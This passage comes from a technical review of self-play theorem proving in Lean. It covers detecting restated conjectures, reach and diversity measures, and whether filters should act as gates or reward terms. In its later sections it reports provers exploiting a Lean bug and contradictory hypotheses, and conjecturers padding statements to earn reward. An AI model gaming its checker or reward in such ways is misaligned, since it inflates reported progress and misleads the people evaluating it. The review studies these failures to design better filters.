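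Ye and colleagues turned embeddings off for the same task. Their program grouped statements by linking matching pairs, so if A matched B and B matched C, all three went into one group, even if A and C were different theorems. With embeddings, such chains could merge unrelated theorems. Even without embeddings, the largest group contained 106 statements.

After removing duplicates, Ye and colleagues set aside 1,000 statements for testing and asked five Claude models to compare each with its 64 nearest neighbours in their library of proved theorems. Of these statements, 256 were flagged by at least two models. Not all 256 are strict duplicates, because the models were told to flag changed constants and proofs that could be copied over, as well as restatements. But the result suggests that text-based checks miss many statements closely related to theorems already in the library.

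None of these scores proves that a conjecture restates a known theorem. A theorem and its converse may get nearly the same embedding because they use the same words, and a judge may overlook a missing minus sign.

### Why any two proved theorems are equivalent

The earlier theorem `restated` says "not z < 0" where `known` says 0 ≤ z. Standardising names doesn't reveal the match, and neither do the eight rewriting rules, because the two conditions are linked by a fact about real numbers. A natural solution is to ask Lean for a proof of each theorem from the other. But this test also accepts pairs with nothing in common:

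```
theorem unrelated : Nat.Prime 5 ↔ Irrational (√2) :=
  ⟨fun _ => irrational_sqrt_two, fun _ => by norm_num⟩
```

The sign ↔ means "if and only if". The first half of the proof has to show that √2 is irrational, assuming that 5 is prime. It does not use that assumption, as the underscore indicates, and instead cites the theorem about √2 from Mathlib. The second half does not use its assumption either and proves directly that 5 is prime.

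This example comes from *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026). *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme one, the equivalence of Fermat's Last Theorem and 1 + 1 = 2. Lean has been able to prove this equivalence since Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in September 2026.

This makes plain logical equivalence useless as a test for copying in self-play. In STP and *CompassPlay*, the seed already has a proof, and a conjecture earns reward only if the prover proves it. Combining the two proofs shows that the seed and conjecture are equivalent, so the test would classify every rewarded conjecture as a restatement. In SGS, however, the targets are unsolved, so a proof that a proved conjecture implies its target would solve the target.

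### Limiting the effort

One response is to accept only proofs that a weak search can find. The BEq+ test, from *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), checks whether a fixed series of tactics, starting with `exact?`, can prove each of two statements from the other. Researchers developed it to compare machine translations with trusted Lean versions, but it could also compare a conjecture with its seed. *AIProver* (2026) uses the same series of tactics with a limit of 30 seconds per attempt.

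An even tighter limit allows Lean to unfold definitions and compute, but not to search for a proof. Li and colleagues consider this too strict. This check can match 1 + 1 = 2 with 2 = 2, but it misses a copy that swaps the terms of a sum, such as y + x for x + y. *ProofBridge* (2025) adds a few limited tactics, such as `ring`, which proves polynomial equations.

A time limit works only if both statements are hard to prove outright. `exact?` can prove any Mathlib theorem in one step, however long the original proof was. Yu and colleagues tested BEq+ on 50 pairs of unrelated but provable statements, and it accepted 94% to 96% of them. On 2,236 pairs that people had labelled as different, it wrongly accepted 2 with its standard tactics, 4 with `aesop` added and 16 with a language model. A better prover therefore makes this test accept more wrong pairs, which is a problem in self-play because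 the prover keeps improving.

*AIProver* makes the related point that if automation can prove a theorem unaided, it can also prove that any statement implies the theorem. BEq+ can therefore misclassify an easy theorem as a restatement. This matters less when filtering conjectures, since easy ones are unwanted anyway, than when estimating how often a conjecturer copies.

Each direction of implication is also informative on its own. *AIProver* gives half marks to a translation that is provably weaker or stronger than the trusted version. In self-play, a conjecture that follows from its seed but doesn't imply it is a special case or a weakened version, like STP's conjecture about remainders. If the conjecture implies its seed but doesn't follow from it, it generalises the seed, and a filter should keep it.

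### Requiring the proof to use the other statement

Neither half of the proof of `unrelated` uses its assumption. *ITPEval* (2026) sets up most of the tactics in its version of the test so that a successful proof must use the assumed statement.

Checking that a proof mentions the other statement is not enough. Li and colleagues found a pair in which BEq+ inserted the assumption's name into a tactic, but the assumption never appeared in the proof term that Lean checked. They therefore define which steps may lead from one statement to another:

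- rearranging the logic, for example by reordering hypotheses
- rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library
- adding a variable or substituting a value for one
- weakening the statement, for example by dropping part of an "and".

Two statements are equivalent if a chain of such steps leads from each to the other. `known` and `restated` should pass because Mathlib contains the theorem that "not p < q" is equivalent to q ≤ p.

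Their search program looks for these chains and then audits the proof terms. One audit repeats a step without the assumption and rejects the proof if the step still succeeds. Another rejects proofs that derive the goal from contradictory hypotheses, since a vacuous conjecture follows from any seed. On 100 non-equivalent pairs, half of them built to test the audits, the program accepted none and BEq+ accepted 54.

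On a broader set of 1,303 pairs, every pair the program accepted was equivalent, but it found only 65.6% of the equivalent pairs. More computing time hardly helped. A language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, found more proofs, but when asked for any proof that compiled, it also proved both directions for about 40% of 104 non-equivalent pairs. An audit of its proofs rejected all of those pairs and, with the best of four prompts, accepted 330 of 407 equivalent ones. A self-play system could use its own prover in the same way. As the prover improved, it would help find restatements without making unrelated theorems look equivalent.

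Yu and colleagues instead compare statements part by part. If both statements have hypotheses, their test requires the hypotheses to be equivalent and, separately, the conclusions to be equivalent. It accepted none of the 50 unrelated pairs. By its definition, however, it would treat "if x > 1, then x² ≥ 0" and "if x > 1, then |x| ≥ 0" as equivalent, because the hypotheses match and both conclusions hold for every real x. Padded conjectures often have conclusions that don't depend on their hypotheses, so the test could make this mistake in self-play.

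Leßmann and colleagues use the strictest method. When their program reports a duplicate, it gives Lean a proof that the two theorems are equivalent, without using either theorem's own proof. Because this equivalence proof would be valid even if both theorems were unproved, it shows that the statements have the same structure, not merely that both are true.

The table shows how several detectors classify the example theorems, with `known` as the seed. The entries follow from the detectors' definitions. Embeddings are missing because their scores depend on the model.

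| Detector | `renamed` | `restated` | `trans`, a different theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Misses it | Misses it | Correctly passes it |
| Standardised names | Catches it | Misses it | Correctly passes it |
| Normal form with eight rules | Catches it | Misses it | Correctly passes it |
| Raw token overlap above 0.8 | Misses it (0.41) | Misses it (0.32) | Wrongly flags it (0.83) |
| Any proof in each direction | Catches it | Catches it | Wrongly flags it |
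| Allowed steps in each direction | Catches it | Catches it | Correctly passes it |

*ITPEval* notes that a failed search does not prove that two statements differ, so the allowed-steps test would probably underestimate how often a conjecturer restates theorems. Tests that accept any proof could overestimate it.

### Counting how far a prover's knowledge reaches

Even if every restatement were removed, a conjecturer could still produce endless close variants of the same theorem. Thomas Chen and Zhiyuan Li study this problem in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, using a graph in which each point is a theorem. Two theorems are linked if every prover of a given type has a similar chance of proving either. The conjecturer moves at random from a theorem to one linked to it, and the prover trains on the theorems the conjecturer reaches.

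Under their assumptions, the number of theorems that the prover can reliably prove after t rounds is at least a constant times

((1 − ε) ÷ (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²ᵗ

Here ε is the largest share of the training theorems that the prover may fail to learn. For the simplest random conjecturer, at least 1/κ of the links from any finite group of theorems must lead outside it. If κ = 2 and ε = 5%, the lower bound grows by 18% per round, or about 3,700-fold over 50 rounds.

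These theorems could all be very similar. Some could even be renamed copies of each other, because each point in the graph is a statement exactly as written.

Chen and Li's second objective instead counts the theorems within a few steps of something the prover can prove. Suppose a graph has ten clusters of 100 theorems each, with links between all the theorems in a cluster and almost none between clusters. A prover that can prove ten theorems can reach about 100 theorems in one step if the ten are all in one cluster, and all 1,000 if there is one in each cluster.

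Their diversity measure applies the same idea to the theorems in the training data:

diversity = 1 ÷ Σ (q(x)² ÷ π(x))

The sum runs over all theorems x, and q(x) is the probability of ending at x after picking a theorem from the training data and taking a fixed number of random steps. π(x) is the long-run share of time that a random walk spends at x, which here is 1/1,000 for every theorem. With one step, training on ten theorems from the same cluster gives a diversity of about 0.1, and training on one from each cluster gives about 1. Chen and Li prove that high diversity guarantees a large reach if the prover learns most of its training theorems.

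They also describe a conjecturer that chooses neighbours to maximise this measure. In a simplified graph with clusters of 1,000 theorems, where each theorem is linked to one counterpart in each of five other clusters, this conjecturer leaves its cluster on about 83% of steps, compared with about 0.5% for a random conjecturer.

Chen and Li have not tested this in a training run. It requires a way to list a theorem's neighbours and estimate how similar they are. They suggest using learned embeddings to estimate similarity, but these could confuse distinct theorems here too. Copies can also inflate reach, since a cluster of 1,000 renamings of one theorem counts as 1,000 theorems. Merging statements with the same normal form before building the graph would remove the most obvious copies.

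## What do empty conjectures cost the prover, and where should a filter act?

Empty conjectures use up compute, may teach the prover habits that don't help with real theorems, and can inflate the number of theorems it appears to have proved. Published experiments measure some of the wasted compute and some of the inflation, mostly outside self-play. The claim about habits is an inference from how training works.

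### Wasted attempts and training updates

An openly trivial statement costs little more than the attempts the prover makes at it. Many systems train with GRPO, a method that compares each attempt with the others at the same statement. If r is 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a rejected one, an attempt's weight in training is

advantage = (r − average r) ÷ standard deviation of r

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, point out that when all attempts at a statement succeed or all fail, the advantages are all zero and the prover learns nothing from the statement. SGS similarly ignores problems with a pass rate above one half.

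A disguised triviality does affect training. At pass rate s, the formula gives each accepted proof an advantage of √((1 − s) ÷ s). This is about 2.6 when one attempt in eight succeeds and 0.38 when seven in eight succeed. The single success therefore gets seven times the weight of each of the seven, whether the prover found a clever argument or a hidden contradiction.

The SGS runs allow a rough estimate of how much compute padding uses. Late in training, about 1,200 of the 3,323 targets were still unsolved. With one conjecture for each and eight attempts per conjecture, the prover made about 9,600 attempts at conjectures per round, compared with 26,584 at targets. In the run without the Guide, over 80% of conclusions eventually contained "or". If most of those were padded, padding took up about a fifth of all proof attempts. Bailey and colleagues found that this run produced more solvable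 conjectures but did not solve more targets as a result. They did not measure how much better it would have done without the padded ones.

False statements waste compute differently, because a prover can attempt them forever. Xin and colleagues found that at least 20% of their machine-translated statements were still incorrect after filtering, so they searched for proofs of each statement and its negation at the same time. Vacuous statements don't cause this problem because they have proofs, but any that get past the filters go straight into the training data.

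### Learning to look for contradictions

A prover trained on many proofs that begin with `exfalso` should become more likely to begin that way on its targets. If a target's hypotheses are consistent, searching them for a contradiction cannot succeed.

A prover's habit of looking for contradictions would have to be strong to matter much. Suppose a prover has a 1% chance of proving a target on each attempt, and so a 7.7% chance over eight attempts. If it wastes a tenth of its attempts looking for contradictions, the chance falls to 7.0%, and if it wastes half of them, to 3.9%.

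No published run appears to have measured whether training teaches a prover to look for contradictions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model's proof of the contradictory CombiBench problem, which shows that a model can exploit a contradiction, but not that training taught it to look for one. They also describe at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that exploited a bug in older versions of Lean rather than an empty statement. They expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that increases reward.

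Accepted proofs can also contain useless steps. One theorem in LeanConjecturer's topology library states that the interior of A ∪ B lies inside the interior of its closure, and unnecessarily assumes that A and B are pre-open. The printed proof is complete after two steps, but about 20 more follow with no goals left to prove. Onda and colleagues suggest that the model cannot detect when a proof is complete. A reward that depends only on acceptance gives the extra steps as much credit as the two that complete the proof.

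Practice with contradictions can also be useful. A proof that splits into cases often has to rule some out by deriving False from the assumptions of each impossible case. Proving vacuous conjectures trains that skill, though proving theorems with real content can train it too.

### Inflated counts

Every empty statement with an accepted proof adds one to the number of proved conjectures. Benchmarks give some idea of how much faulty statements can distort a score, in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 problems that had mechanically proven defects and were unprovable as written. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B went from solving none to solving three, and another prover went from none to two. Statements that are weaker than intended can raise scores instead. The pass rates of the provers the researchers tested fell on a version of ProofNet that repairs such statements.

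A weak statement can also make a result look more important than it is. Aristotle, an AI prover from Harmonic, solved a formal version of problem 124 on a list of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, this version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

SGS measures progress by counting solved targets, so empty conjectures can't inflate its results directly, but vacuous targets can. The fitted long-run gap between the full system and the version without the Guide is only about 53 targets. If 2% of the targets were vacuous, there would be 66 of them, and a prover that was better at finding contradictions could solve more of them without being better at mathematics.

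A filter can correct a count without affecting training. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, a verified statement returns to unverified when the vacuity check flags its proof. The checks are strict because the project would rather flag some correct statements than miss incorrect ones. This works well for a count, because a false alarm only leaves a theorem out until someone reviews it.

### More proofs of the same conjectures

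LeanConjecturer's training experiment shows that the number of accepted proofs can rise while the number of proved statements barely changes. Onda and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B with GRPO on the 192 topology conjectures mentioned earlier, all generated from a single file, and then tested it on the same conjectures, with 128 attempts at each. An epoch is one pass through the training set, and the last column gives the number of accepted proofs per proved conjecture.

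| Training | Accepted proofs (of 24,576) | Conjectures proved (of 192) | Average per proved conjecture (of 128) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,285 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 epoch | 2,306 | 48 | 48 |
| 10 epochs | 3,657 | 49 | 75 |
| 34 epochs | 5,307 | 50 | 106 |

The number of accepted proofs more than doubled, but the prover proved only three more conjectures. Those three may partly reflect luck, because a conjecture that the prover has a 0.5% chance of proving per attempt goes unproved in 128 attempts about half the time. Training mostly made the prover more reliable on conjectures it could already prove, raising its success rate on them from 38% to 83%.

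The experiment cannot establish that this practice was redundant, although it looks that way, because nobody knows how many of the 192 conjectures are false. If the 142 that remained unproved were all false, the prover would have proved every true conjecture in the set. The researchers also added 121 conjectures about semi-open sets after the tenth epoch, so the last row reflects different training data as well as more training.

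The training method could also have produced the pattern in LeanConjecturer, even if the conjectures had been varied and meaningful. He et al. trained an earlier DeepSeek prover with GRPO on about 9,600 ordinary problems, almost all from Lean Workbook and already known to have proofs. On 200 held-out problems, the trained prover did much better than the original with up to 16 attempts, but worse with several hundred. GRPO rarely made the least likely correct proofs more likely. When they gave rarer proofs more reward and trained on each batch twice, the prover solved 8,065 of the training problems in one pass, compared with 7,860 for standard GRPO and 7,707 for the original.

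A small test on new material is consistent with narrow practice. On 14 conjectures about alpha-open sets, the number of accepted proofs rose from 466 to 536 out of 1,792 attempts after training, but the prover solved 9 conjectures both before and after. Fourteen conjectures are too few to be conclusive. A better experiment would train two copies of the prover for the same length of time, one on the full set and one on a set without near-duplicates, and test both on other theorems.

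### Training on higher-rated and lower-rated statements

Xin and colleagues ran a comparison closer to this design, using the same model ratings that they used to filter their translated statements. They fine-tuned one copy of DeepSeekMath-Base, a general mathematical model, on proofs of statements rated "excellent", "good" or "above average", and another on an equal amount of proof data for statements rated "fair" or "poor". Each copy then had 128 attempts at each problem in miniF2F, which has 244 validation and 244 test problems.

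| Fine-tuning data | Validation problems solved | Test problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 27.5% |
| Lower-rated statements | 41.4% | 38.1% |
| Higher-rated statements | 48.8% | 42.6% |

The model trained on the higher-rated data solved 18 more validation problems (7.4 percentage points) and 11 more test problems (4.5 points) than the one trained on the lower-rated data. The lower-rated data still produced about 70% as much improvement. A prover can evidently learn a great deal about writing Lean proofs from statements that a model rates as poor.

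The ratings do not directly measure emptiness. The prompt's criteria were relevance to current research, depth, links to other fields, the needs of the Lean community and innovativeness. It did not mention contradictory hypotheses, which were checked separately. The rating model was also given sample problems from miniF2F's validation set, so it may have given higher ratings to statements that resemble the benchmark. The comparison used a fixed dataset, whereas in self-play a conjecturer can produce more and more of one kind of bad statement.

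### One vacuous conjecture under two kinds of filter

A filter can gate the prover's training data or serve as a term in the conjecturer's reward. These two uses have different effects on the earlier conjecture about three positive numbers with sum 1 and product 1. Suppose it appears in a round of SGS and the prover finds the contradiction in two of its eight attempts. The pass rate is 1/4, so the difficulty reward is 3/4.

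If a judge gives the conjecture a quality score of zero, the conjecturer earns nothing for it. SGS reinforces statements that earned more, without directly training the conjecturer to avoid those that earned zero, so similar vacuous statements become rarer over later rounds. In the meantime, the prover trains on both proofs, because SGS selects the prover's training data by pass rate, regardless of the Guide's score. The actual Guide would probably score the conjecture above zero, as with the earlier vacuous example.

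A gate acts immediately. The system could recompile both proofs with an opaque conclusion, find that they still work and discard them. The prover would then learn nothing from the conjecture. But unless the gate also affected the reward, the conjecturer would still receive a reward of 3/4 and write more conjectures like it.

| Filter | Conjecturer's reward | Prover trains on the proofs | Likely effect on similar conjectures |
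|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | Yes | More, until the prover learns to spot the contradiction |
| Reward term only | 0 | Yes | Gradually fewer |
| Gate only | 3/4 | No | More, and they stay hard |
| Both | 0 | No | Gradually fewer |

A gate that keeps vacuous conjectures out of the prover's training data, but leaves the conjecturer's reward unchanged, could make the problem worse. Without any filter, the prover gets better at finding contradictions in the hypotheses, so its pass rate on these conjectures rises and the conjecturer's reward for them falls. The gate removes that practice, so vacuous conjectures stay difficult and keep earning reward. In the extreme case, the conjecturer would write little else and the prover would have only the targets to train on. These outcomes follow from the update rules, but nobody has tested them in a theorem-proving run.

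### Survive or Collapse

*Survive or Collapse* tested a gate and different rewards separately, using programs instead of theorems. One 4-billion-parameter model acted as both proposer, writing a Python function and an input, and solver, predicting the output. The gate admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Without the gate, every response in a readable format entered the pool.

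The solver earned reward either for predicting the true output or for matching its other answers, whether or not they were right. The proposer's reward was one minus the solver's pass rate. The researchers repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operations, where every accepted program has exactly one whole-number output. The table gives the solver's accuracy after training. Ranges cover runs with different proposer rewards.

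| Gate | Solver rewarded for | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Correct output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Correct output | Below 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | Below 1% | 18–38% |
| Untrained model | | 14% | 53% |

With the gate, every Python run improved on the untrained model, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreement. Without it, every run collapsed. In those runs, a solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer every time. When the reward was for correctness, the pool filled with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering, so the solver had no reliable answer to learn.

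The researchers also let the gate admit a fraction of the invalid programs, with the solver rewarded for agreement. At 5%, the gap between agreement and correctness during training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the validation problems barely changed. Accuracy was still 65% when the gate admitted 20% of the invalid programs, but only 0.4% when it admitted 40%. A training problem can therefore develop well before test scores fall. In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5%. By step 500, accuracy was 48%, compared with 69% for a gate that stayed strict. This drop is surprisingly large, since a 5% leak from the start had done little harm, and it may mean that results vary considerably between runs.

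Predicting a program's output, unlike proving a theorem, doesn't require an argument. The setting closest to Lean is the artificial language with reward for correct outputs, because Lean's verdicts are also deterministic and correct. Removing the gate there did not cause a collapse. The solver stayed near its untrained level, while the gated run did somewhat better. The paper's conclusion that no reward is sufficient without a gate therefore applies more clearly to Python than to theorem proving. The paper's explanation is that the artificial language's interpreter already does the gate's job, and Lean's checker does much the same.

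The gate also tests whether a program has a definite output, not whether predicting that output teaches anything. A program that ignores its input and prints 0 would pass, just as a vacuous theorem passes Lean's check. So the study is good evidence that invalid tasks can ruin self-play, but it does not show that removing valid but empty tasks would help.

### Matching the filter to the evidence

A filter's mistakes have different consequences depending on whether it acts as a gate or as a reward term. When a gate wrongly rejects a good conjecture, the prover loses a few proofs, and when it misses an empty one, the prover trains on some useless proofs. With a reward term, the same mistakes teach the conjecturer to avoid the whole kind of statement that was wrongly rejected and to write more conjectures like the empty one that was missed.

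This favours using proof-based checks in both places. When a proof compiles with an opaque conclusion, the system can discard it and withhold the reward with little risk, provided it exempts nonexistence theorems. A language model's quality rating is less certain, and Xin and colleagues' comparison suggests that filtering by ratings would throw away useful training data. Ratings fit better in the reward, where they can steer the conjecturer towards better statements without removing the others from training.

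The supply of conjectures also limits how strict a gate can be. In *Survive or Collapse*, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the training pool late in the strictest run, mainly because few were of suitable difficulty for the solver. Adding a gate for content would reduce the supply further unless the reward also encouraged the proposer to replace the removed conjectures.

*Survive or Collapse* says its gate could be combined with SGS's Guide. A direct test would be to repeat SGS, changed only to discard the proofs of any conjecture the Guide scores as zero, and compare the number of targets solved.
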